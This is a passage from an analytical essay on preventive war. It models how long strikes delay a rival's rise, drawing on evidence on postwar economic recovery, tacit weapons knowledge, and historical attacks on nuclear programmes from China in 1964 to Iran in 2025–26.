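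Waiting can also reduce the doubt. In Bas and Coe's model, the attacker sometimes learns that the programme is still in its first stage and can put off deciding whether to attack. Without such news, it increasingly suspects that the second stage has begun. If the rival has a 10% chance per period of completing the first stage and a 30% chance of completing the second, the attacker's estimate that the second stage has begun levels off at about 26%, because a rival that had got that far would probably have the weapon by now. If the chances are reversed, the estimate climbs towards certainty. A rival that still has its designs after an attack would probably get through the early stage faster the second time, so an attacker that heard nothing would become alarmed sooner. Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring generally makes the attacker more willing to wait and mistaken wars less likely.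 An attack that drives the programme into hiding would have the opposite effect.

A state can learn about a rival by less drastic means than attacking it. In Yoder's model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, limited containment by a declining state gives the rising state less reason to disguise its intentions. This can make preventive war avoidable even when the declining state starts out very unsure of those intentions.

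### Attacks that speed the rise

An attack can also make the rise more likely. Suppose that, left alone, the rival has an even chance of going ahead, so that peace is again worth 6.4 to the declining state. An attack delays the rival by five periods but convinces its government that it must go ahead afterwards. The declining state then gets 6.04 minus the cost of the attack, so it would have done better to leave the rival alone even if attacking were free. A free attack would have to delay the rival by eight periods to be worthwhile.

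The same reaction can deter an attack if the attacker expects it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists proliferation among the ways a nuclear programme can give a country leverage before it has any weapons, because the country can respond to an attack by building the bomb. Mueller makes the related point that open attacks on an enemy's military capabilities, including its military AI, encourage the enemy to see the attacker as a threat it has to reduce, or as a state preparing for war.

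Being good at slowing a rival's rise may not help either. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram models a rising state that doesn't know how well its opponent can degrade its growth, and so doesn't know how fast it can rise without provoking the opponent. He finds that when the opponent is better able to interfere, the rising state can react in ways that leave the opponent worse off.

### Other models of a temporary setback

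Among published models, Schram's *Hassling* (2021) comes closest to describing an attack that only postpones a shift in power. Hassling is limited conflict, short of war, that degrades a rival's growth. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) summarise Schram as finding that a declining state can resolve the commitment problem by using low-level conflict to slow the shift.

In Powell's game, if the rival's odds climb from 0.3 to 0.7 in three equal steps instead of one, the best peace is worth 5.92 to the declining state and war is worth 5.6, so it keeps the peace. It could give up as much as 0.32 to slow the rise and still prefer this to war. The extension above is less favourable, because the rival's odds jump by the full 0.4 once the delay ends. It therefore matters a lot whether an attack slows the whole rise or only postpones the jump. Postponement seems the better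 description for a rival that still has its designs, because such a rival doesn't have to repeat the research one step at a time and can return to its old path as soon as it has replaced the equipment.

Most of the other models treat a war as final. Liu and Wen adapt the standard game to trade wars and derive a cost below which the declining state will fight. That threshold doesn't depend on how long a war delays the rise, because a war in their game resolves the crisis permanently. They acknowledge that assuming a war forever destroys the unrealised gains from trade may seem too strong, but say their results hold if it makes efficient trade sufficiently less likely in future.

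*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI and wants to convince its rival that it won't use the advantage against the rival's sovereignty. The state can send a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict, which would end the game. If the conflict only postponed the advantage, the rival would gain less from fighting, and a weaker signal would probably be enough to keep the peace.

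Assuming that war ends a rival's rise permanently can reverse a model's predictions. Bas and Coe find that when a rival's programme becomes much faster, the attacker generally strikes sooner, often so much sooner that the rival becomes less likely to get the weapon. In their model, the payoff from war lasts forever, whatever the rival knows. But a rival that keeps its designs and trained staff would also rebuild faster after the attack. If the delay is five periods instead of fourteen, the largest loss that would justify attacking falls from 2.04 to 1.08. The rival's knowledge makes an early attack seem more urgent but also less useful, and which effect is larger depends on how quickly the rival can replace what it lost.

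## How much of a country's strength survives the destruction of its facilities?

Economists and political scientists have measured how countries, cities and university departments recover from war. Their results give a rough idea of T, how long an attack holds back a rival, though none of them set out to estimate it.

### Defeated powers

*The Costs of Major Wars* (Organski and Kugler, 1977) compared countries' growth before and after major wars in 32 cases, covering winners, losers and countries that stayed out. War made little difference to the power of winners and neutrals. Losers fell well behind at first, but the effect of losing faded within 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor.

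A country that loses a quarter of its output and then resumes its usual growth of 3% a year stays permanently about ten years behind where it would have been. To close the gap in 15 years, it has to grow at about 5% a year. The phoenix factor is the claim that defeated countries do close this gap, which would mean that even the lead a victor gains by crushing a rival's economy is temporary.

In the running example, a war that costs the declining state 2 has to hold the rival back for at least 14 years to be worthwhile. A setback of 15 to 20 years would justify it only if the rival stayed weak throughout and then regained its strength all at once. But economies recover gradually. If the rival's chance of winning rises evenly from 30% to 70% over those years, and it accepts a share that matches its chance at the time, the highest cost that would justify the war falls from between 2.1 and 2.3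 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so a war that costs 2 would be a mistake.

The estimate of 15 to 20 years is based on the few great powers that lost the two world wars, and Germany lost both.

### Bombed cities and districts

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) uses the Allied bombing of Japan to test theories of why some cities are larger than others. If cities grow at random, a city that loses half its people should show no tendency to recover. If cities grow because they are already large, a large enough shock could permanently lower a city's rank. If cities grow where there are rivers, harbours and flat land, a bombed city should return to its former rank. Most of the bombed cities regained their former rank within about 15 years. Geography seems to be a large part of the reason, since the rankings of Japan's regions by population density in the year 725 and in 1998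 have a correlation of 0.71.

*A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, a later paper by Davis and Weinstein (2004), examined 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries. Bombed cities typically regained their prewar share of the country's manufacturing, and even their particular prewar industries.

Geography doesn't fully explain these recoveries. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a block-by-block study of Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of business within five years of the atomic bomb, and that the location's observed advantages did not account for this. One plausible reason is that, even with the buildings gone, survivors knew where the centre had been and expected others to return there.

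Both of Davis and Weinstein's papers measure how each city did compared with other Japanese cities. If the war had made every city poorer by the same proportion, the ranking would not have changed. Their results are therefore better evidence about where people rebuild than about how much of a country's strength comes back.

Vietnam is a harder test because it was one of the world's poorest countries. Between 1964 and 1973, the US Air Force dropped about 6.2 million tons of bombs and other munitions on Indochina, almost three times as much as it had used in the Second World War. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) uses American military records to calculate how many bombs, missiles and rockets fell on each square kilometre of 584 districts. About 70% of them fell on a tenth of the districts.

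American commanders did not choose targets at random, and they may have bombed poor areas more heavily, in which case later poverty there would not prove lasting damage. To address this, Miguel and Roland used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. Some of the heaviest bombing took place near that line, which Soviet and American negotiators had settled on in 1954 for reasons unrelated to the local economy.

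Miguel and Roland estimate that bombing a Vietnamese district at the average intensity of 32 bombs, missiles and rockets per square kilometre, compared with no bombing, raised its 1999 poverty rate by less than one percentage point. The plausible effects ranged from a reduction of 1.9 points to an increase of 3.5, when 41% of the country's people were poor. They also found no lasting harm to literacy or population density, and more heavily bombed areas had better access to electricity. *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"* (2023) corrects an error that had placed every district about two degrees too far north and 17 districts on the wrong side of the former border between North and South Vietnam. The correction changed the estimates only modestly.

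The study gives much less evidence about how long recovery took, because reliable local figures are missing for the 1970s and 1980s. In 1992–93, almost twenty years after the bombing ended, consumption still appeared somewhat lower in the heavily bombed provinces, though the difference was statistically weak. Consumption grew faster there over the following decade. The bombed districts had caught up by about 2000, but the study can't establish whether they needed five years or twenty-five, which would matter to a preventive attacker.

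Miguel and Roland compare Vietnamese districts with each other, so they can't measure the war's effect on Vietnam as a whole. They note that income per head in 2005 was about 2.7 times as high in Thailand as in Vietnam, and five times as high in Malaysia, which avoided the war. They call the comparison speculative because the countries also had different policies and institutions, but their main results would not show a national loss of that kind.

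### Why buildings come back

The usual explanation is the neoclassical growth model, which economists use to describe how a country accumulates capital (its machines, buildings and roads). Suppose that output per worker is A × kᵅ. Here k is capital per worker, α measures how much capital matters, and A stands for everything else that makes workers productive, including technology, skills and institutions. Each year the country invests a share i of its output. It also loses a share m of its capital per worker, because equipment wears out and new workers need equipment too. Capital stops growing when investment only just covers this loss, at

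k* = (iA / m)^(1/(1 − α)).

The formula for k* doesn't include the country's current capital. A country that loses half its factories is therefore heading for the same k* as before, provided that A and the other terms have not changed. It also grows faster than usual on the way, because an extra machine adds more to output when machines are scarce.

The next table applies the model to three countries, using the common textbook values of one third for α and 6% for m. The numbers are illustrative. Each entry is the country's output as a percentage of what it would have been without the war.

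| | Straight after the war | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses half its capital, invests as before | 79 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Loses half its capital, invests half as much again until it recovers | 79 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Keeps its capital, loses a tenth of A | 90 | 89 | 87 | 86 |

Losing capital weakens a country more at first, but the effect fades. The effect of losing knowledge or institutions is permanent and even grows a little, because a less productive country can't maintain as much equipment as before.

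With surviving knowledge alone, however, a country recovers slowly. One that invests as before is still 9% short after twenty years, while one that raises investment by half, say from 20% to 30% of output, recovers in about 14. The fast recoveries on record probably needed extra money as well as surviving skills. In Vietnam, for example, the state invested 31% more per head in heavily bombed provinces than in the others from 1981 to 1985, and 50% more in 1985 alone. New equipment may also be better than what it replaces, which could help explain the advantage in electricity.

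The Vietnamese also protected the people and skills behind A during the war. Teachers and students split into small groups to avoid the bombing, and literacy campaigns in the North continued. Some industries spread their work over several sites. Up to half a million people in North Vietnam worked on repairs, and where bombs had wrecked a bridge, drivers used dirt fords, pontoons or bridges hidden under water.

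### When the damage lasts

A country could fail to recover if the war made it so poor that people had to consume everything they produced, leaving nothing to invest. Miguel and Roland tested for such a poverty trap in Vietnam and found no sign of one. They suggest that a reasonably capable government can usually avoid it by moving resources to the worst-hit areas.

Laos seems to have done worse. *Collateral Damage* (2024), a study of the secret American bombing there from 1964 to 1973, finds that heavily bombed districts still have lower income per head. An increase of one standard deviation in bombing (a typical difference between places) goes with GDP per head 7.1% lower almost fifty years after the war. Unexploded bombs, which can keep farmland out of use for decades, are probably part of the reason. Even in Vietnam, Miguel and Roland found hints of lasting poverty in Quang Tri, where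 only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped the bombing, though they call this speculative.

Bombing can also harm institutions, which are part of A in the growth model. In *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin used the fact that the Americans chose targets in Vietnam partly with an algorithm that rounded its scores, so two places with almost identical scores could get different amounts of bombing. More bombing weakened local government, reduced participation in non-communist civic life and increased communist insurgent activity. Because the bombing damaged the institutions of America's ally and strengthened those of its enemy, this evidence gives little support for attacking a rival.

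### Buildings or scientists?

Growth models treat technology, A, as a single number, but an attacker would want to know whether it lies in documents, equipment or people. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombers later destroyed university buildings. Both losses varied widely across science departments. Neither had much to do with how good a department's research was, which makes the comparison unusually clear.

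"Bombs, Brains, and Science" measures how Nazi dismissals of scientists and Allied bombing in the Second World War affected the output of university science departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05. The effect of the bombing faded, but the effect of the dismissals lasted. Losing a star scientist did much more damage than losing an average one.

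This is the best direct evidence that people matter more than facilities in producing knowledge, but the ratio may be different today. Physicists in the 1930s could do important work with fairly cheap apparatus. A field that depends on a few very expensive machines could lose more from bombing.

Waldinger also measured losses to German departments, not to the world. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and took their skills to British and American universities, so the knowledge survived but Germany had less of it. That result would satisfy an attacker who cares only about one rival, but it is hard to achieve from the air. Germany's own government was able to drive its scientists out because it controlled the universities. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to move German rocket engineers to their own countries in 1945 and 1946 because their armies occupied Germany.

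### Can a country forget how to build a weapon?

A team may know more than it can write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi make this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), using the history of the bomb and interviews with its designers. Designers develop much of their judgement by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs perform in tests. If countries stopped designing weapons and the last designers retired without training successors, the documents would still exist, but a new team would have to rediscover much of what the old one knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented.

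Part of their case is that copying a bomb has been surprisingly slow. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it still needed four years from the start of its full-scale programme in 1945 to its first test in 1949. The Americans had taken about three years to develop the original. This fits the argument but isn't decisive, because the Soviet programme also had to find uranium and build reactors. If those tasks caused most of the delay, facilities were the bottleneck, and a bombed programme would be slow to recover for the same reason.

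A clearer case of forgetting involves a secret material, code-named Fogbank, in an American warhead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, reported in 2009 that the agency responsible for the warheads no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records when it produced the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood the process had left. This happened without any attack, while the government still had the money for the weapon and wanted to keep it. The agency eventually made Fogbank again.

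A team loses its skills slowly, over years of disuse. If its laboratory is destroyed, it can carry on in another building or train new people while it waits for equipment. An attack that stops work for two years may therefore cause very little loss of skill, while a treaty or an occupation that kept the team apart for twenty years could cause a lot. The team would lose its skills faster if its members were killed or dispersed.

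The claim that knowledge can't be destroyed is most reliable for designs and files, provided that someone keeps a copy. It holds for a team's knowledge only while the members are alive, free to work and in touch with each other. A stolen design is also less useful to a new rival that lacks the team's tacit knowledge, so an attacker who breaks up the team has less reason to fear that someone else will quickly take its place.

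### What happened after the wars

Occupation, aid and post-war settlements make all of these recoveries hard to interpret. West Germany and Japan rebuilt with American aid and access to American markets, because the United States wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. Organski and Kugler evidently saw the problem, since their later book *The War Ledger* has an appendix on post-war American aid. A state that had just fought a preventive war would not want its rival to recover, and might impose sanctions. Vietnam is closer to this situation. The United States kept a trade embargo on Vietnam until 1994, and the bombed provinces seem to have done most of their visible catching up after Vietnam's market reforms of the late 1980s.

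The available records may also give too favourable a picture of recovery. Miguel and Roland point out that countries which recover well are more likely to collect the statistics needed for a study like theirs. Countries whose governments collapsed, such as Somalia, are largely missing from the evidence.

Economic recovery is also a poor guide to whether the threat returns. After 1918 the victors limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and demanded reparations, but left a German government in charge of most of the country. Germany was at war with them again in 1939. After 1945 the victors occupied Germany and Japan and helped to remake their governments. Both economies grew faster than almost anyone expected, and neither country has fought its former enemies since. The phoenix factor operated in both periods, but the recovered countries used their strength differently. In the extended model,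 occupation probably raised q, the chance that the rival gives up for good. Bombing without occupation has no comparable way to raise q.

These recoveries also concern whole economies or cities, whereas a weapons programme normally uses a small share of a country's output. A government that badly wants one can give it priority. Replacing half of a nation's capital takes over a decade even with a large increase in investment, but a state could pay for a laboratory worth a thousandth of its annual output from a single year's budget. The delay then depends mostly on how fast the state can build, whether it can still buy specialised equipment, and whether the people who ran the old laboratory are available to run the new one.

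## What have strikes on weapons programmes achieved?

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest available test of how quickly a government can replace a laboratory it badly wants. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms when uranium fuel sits in a working reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which is made in an enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of the rare isotope U-235 from the natural 0.7% to about 90%. Attackers have targeted reactors and enrichment plants because they can't remove knowledge of the basic physics, which has been public since 1945. Few other weapons programmes depend so heavily on large and unusual equipment, so nuclear programmes should be fairly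 good targets for strikes meant to delay them.

### China in 1964

William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, recalled President Kennedy musing that an anonymous aircraft might destroy China's nuclear plants, since "they've only got a couple". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to show that officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to join in, but he rebuffed them. They also discussed China's programme with Taiwan's government and began to consider a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

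Officials in Washington thought bombing would set China back a few years, perhaps four or five. In the running example, a five-year delay justifies a cost of at most 1.08.

Robert Johnson, a State Department official, thought the shift itself (Δ in the model) was small, which makes even a long delay worth little. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his study's finding that a Chinese bomb need not impose new military limits on the American response to aggression in Asia, and that existing policies required no change. He also expected the United States to suffer serious political damage if it acted without the Soviet Union.

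National security adviser McGeorge Bundy was still attracted to using force against China's nuclear programme, but President Lyndon Johnson faced an election and the Soviet Union still wouldn't help. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had assumed that it would use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike planned around plutonium could have left the enrichment plant intact.

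China had also lost its main supplier. Soviet aid began to break down in June 1959, before Moscow had delivered the sample bomb it had promised or any key component of a planned plutonium complex. China still tested a weapon just over five years later. Losing its supplier probably slowed the programme, but nobody knows by how much.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. The attack took less than two minutes and no Israelis died. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said that the strike had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years.

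Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the delay was much shorter, because the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb. He collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. Even the most advanced bomb design, which Iraq may not have been able to build, needs about 5 kg of plutonium.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to reach 5 kg |
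|---|---|---|
| Israel | about 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq (late 1979) | about 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | about 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical and thought that producing a single warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

To build a bomb with plutonium from the Osirak reactor, Iraq would have had to divert it without being noticed. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France supplied the fuel. Reiter concludes that France would have found out and stopped supplying Iraq.

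This affects the size of T, because a strike can delay only what would otherwise have happened. If the reactor was ten years or more from producing a bomb, or would never have produced one, destroying it gained Israel very little time.

Reiter thinks the attack on Osirak may even have sped the programme up, since Saddam Hussein put more resources into it afterwards and moved it underground. Braut-Hegghammer, using newer Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

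The two accounts differ on whether Iraq had a weapons programme before the raid. According to Reiter, Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. If so, the raid strengthened a decision he had already made. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that no weapons programme existed, the raid may have caused the rise it was meant to prevent.

Iraq's new route relied partly on copied knowledge. The bombing had destroyed a reactor that Iraq could not have built itself. To replace it, Iraqi engineers tried to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned, and they drew on American technical papers that were no longer secret. The method was slow and used huge amounts of electricity, but no foreign supplier could cut it off.

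France deserves some of the credit usually given to Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for a new reactor, but France insisted that it run on fuel enriched to only about 7%, which is much less useful for making plutonium, and in the end did not rebuild it. A more willing supplier could have replaced the reactor in a few years. Some experts think the raid made French policy stricter, but Reiter finds no solid evidence for this and points out that François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports, had become president the month before the raid.

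### Iraq after 1991

American and allied aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who arrived afterwards found a much bigger programme than the pilots had known about. The inspectors destroyed equipment and buildings and took Iraq's highly enriched uranium out of the country, while sanctions restricted what Iraq could import. When American forces occupied Iraq in 2003, they found no active nuclear weapons programme.

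Bombing alone would not have ended Iraq's weapons programme, because it missed much of it. But Iraq accepted inspectors only because it had lost a war, so force still helped end the programme.

The knowledge survived throughout. In 2003, Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's work on centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium), led American officials to parts and design documents that had been buried in his garden since the early 1990s. Iraq had not used them, even though inspectors were absent from the end of 1998 until late 2002. Sanctions, fear of another attack and the loss of its equipment seem to have been enough to keep it from restarting the programme. In the extended model, twelve years of pressure kept extending T without removing the rival's ability to start again.

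### Syria, 2007

The best case for a limited strike is Israel's September 2007 attack on a reactor in eastern Syria that North Korea had helped to build. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in one night, and Syria did not retaliate. Syria cleared the site and, as far as anyone knows, never built another reactor.

Syria was also an unusually easy case because it had one reactor, had needed foreign help to build it, and showed no sign of being able to replace it alone. A state that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel has less need of a supplier, and a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns against generalising to such a state from a strike on a single reactor.

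Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, argued for attacking Iran on the grounds that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes had never fully resumed after the raids on them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading at best, given what Iraq did in the ten years after Osirak. Yadlin's claim is much more accurate for Syria.

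### Sabotage at Natanz

In 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely thought to be the work of the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds. It probably ruined about a thousand of them, roughly a tenth of those at the plant. Iran, which built its own centrifuges, replaced them within months and had about 19,000 installed by late 2013. The worm also spread beyond Natanz, which allowed security researchers around the world to take it apart.

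Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers delayed its nuclear programme more than the Stuxnet worm had. Iran accepted a 3.67% limit on enrichment, removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. This delay was also temporary. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually went back to enriching beyond the limits.

Sabotage then caused an explosion that damaged Natanz in April 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time, and it began within days. That uranium is now the material that worries inspectors most. The explosion may not have been the only reason for the decision, because Iran was also negotiating with the other parties to the agreement and may have wanted a stronger bargaining position.

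### How far did the 2025 strikes set Iran back?

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with attacks on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and on a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Estimates of the resulting delay to Iran's nuclear programme differed from the start.

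| Date | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, early assessment | A delay of a few months |
| Late June 2025 | John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | Key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| Late June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of many years |
| Late June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Some enrichment could resume within months |
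| Early July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | A delay of one to two years |
| Summer 2025 | US intelligence agencies | Time to a bomb up from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |
| May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Time to a bomb unchanged since summer 2025 |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Iran could need years to rebuild the plants it lost and still need only months to make one bomb from what it has left. The last two rows come from *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story published by the Miami Herald and based on unnamed officials. They show how long Iran would need to make a bomb if it tried, and imply that the strikes added about six months.

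The running example gives a sense of scale, though it isn't fitted to Iran. If each period is a year, a six-month delay justifies a cost of at most 0.14, and a two-year delay justifies at most 0.50. Whether the strikes were worthwhile could therefore depend on whose estimate of the delay was right, even if the rest of the argument holds.

The estimate that Iran would need 9 to 12 months to build a bomb was nearly a year old when officials repeated it in May 2026. If the estimate was accurate and Iran had started work straight after the strikes, it would have been close to a bomb by then. The unchanged estimate suggests that Iran was not doing that work. In October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no sign of repair or rebuilding at any of the damaged sites since June 2025, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US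 strikes*. The pause had by then lasted 16 months, longer than Iran was thought to need.

A defender of the strikes can count the pause as a success, but its cause is hard to establish. Iran may have feared another attack, may have been rebuilding somewhere else, or may not have been trying to build a bomb at all. It denies ever seeking nuclear weapons, and the IAEA and American intelligence agencies say it stopped work on a warhead in 2003. If Iran was not trying to build a bomb, there may have been no imminent shift in power to postpone.

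### The uranium and the scientists

The strikes did much less to the uranium Iran had already enriched. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Reaching 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%. By a rough calculation, one linked set of 174 of Iran's better centrifuges could enrich enough of this uranium to 90% for one bomb in under a month. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon around it, which presumably accounts for most of the 9 to 12 months.

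Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the uranium is. Fortune (2025) reported that satellites had photographed trucks and bulldozers at Fordow three days before the American attack, and that the tunnel entrances had been filled with dirt. The trucks may have been carrying the dirt, but Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thought it plausible that Iran had moved its uranium out. The IAEA believes that about half of the stock was in tunnels at Isfahan. In 2026, American officials considered sending troops to seize the uranium.

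Israel also killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. Its ambassador to France said in June 2025 that at least 14 had died and that their loss would set Iran back by a number of years. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. He added that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", which is the distinction between written and tacit knowledge.

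The intelligence estimates may miss part of this effect, because outsiders can count damaged centrifuges more easily than they can measure lost experience. But the killing in November 2020 of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel regarded as the head of Iran's weapons effort, did not stop Iran from reaching 60% enrichment five months later. Enriching uranium and designing a warhead take different people, though, so enrichment can speed up while warhead design slows down. Grossi said soon after the strikes that nobody could undo the knowledge or industrial capacity Iran had acquired.

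### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The White House said that stopping Iran from getting a bomb was one of the main goals, but the American attacks concentrated on conventional forces, the arms industry and Iran's leaders. Israel hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant. After two months, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to make a bomb.

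Some analysts told Reuters that few major nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy. If that is right, the first round of strikes had already achieved most of the delay that air attacks could bring, and the second could add little, with much worse consequences. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and set off a global energy crisis. Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that the war was also running down American military stocks by late August. Even a modest delay could justify the Osirak raid, in which Israel lost almost nothing, but a war this damaging would have to bring a very long one.

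Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others have argued that the damage to Iran's air defences should also count, because Iran would find it harder to protect a rush to build a bomb. The damage would make a future attack easier, but does not by itself lengthen the delay.

The attacks also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme. Until June 2025, inspectors could measure Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram. Since then they have visited only the Bushehr power station, from 12 to 15 September 2026, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). In June 2026, Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported Grossi's assurance that inspectors would return to the enrichment sites, but by mid-November they had not.

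The IAEA's biggest worry is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

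This weakens the evidence that Iran has not advanced its nuclear programme. Satellites can show whether anyone is repairing Natanz, but they are much less useful for finding a small plant in a tunnel. The Bulgarian news site Fakti reported from the same Security Council meeting that the IAEA could not confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium. Iraq's experience after Osirak is a reason for caution, because Iraq too moved from a site full of foreign technicians to a programme that outsiders could not see.

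Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that the inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Some Iranians want the country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fighting continued that month, and the United States struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November.

### Which programmes do states attack?

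The clearest systematic evidence is about why states attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, collects data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The data therefore include plans that were never carried out, such as the American ones of 1963–64.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* finds that a state is more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or to consider it, if the two have fought before, if their foreign policy interests are very different, or if the other government is highly autocratic. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not seem to deter attackers. The paper's entry in FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts records that a team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate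 for past violent conflict. That rules out a calculation error, but it doesn't test whether the researchers classified each case correctly.

In the model's terms, governments accept a high k when they believe that Δ is large. The pattern also makes it hard to measure how well strikes work by comparing programmes that were attacked with those that were not. Governments with bitter enemies have the most reason to want a bomb, so they may try harder to rebuild after an attack, which would make strikes look less effective than they are. But attackers also prefer programmes they can destroy in one raid, as in Syria, which would make strikes look more effective than they are. Correcting for both biases would be difficult because there have been so few attacks, several of them on Iraq and Iran.

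### Outlasting a government

Defenders of strikes can argue that delaying a programme is enough. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argued that the Osirak raid only set Saddam back, but by just enough that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War came. The inspections and sanctions that followed kept it from getting one. Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later, but a delay leaves time for such events.

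To add this chance to the formula, suppose that in each year of the delay there is a 5% chance that the rival's government falls or loses a war and the programme ends for good. A five-year delay is then worth a cost of up to 1.43, instead of 1.08, and a war with a cost of 2 has to bring a delay of ten years to be worth fighting, instead of fourteen. The strike only has to keep the weapon out of reach until the government changes, even if it does nothing to cause that change.

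Syria fits this argument well. Its civil war began less than four years after the raid, and Islamic State fighters later overran the area where the reactor had stood. When President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024, over 17 years after the raid, he had no nuclear weapon for his successors to inherit.

Strikes might also discourage other governments from starting weapons programmes. According to a critic in The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, the strategist Matthew Kroenig argues that leaders everywhere must now consider that an illegal weapons programme could bring a devastating confrontation with the United States. The critic disagrees. Governments could also conclude that nuclear weapons would protect them, since nobody has bombed North Korea since it tested one in 2006.

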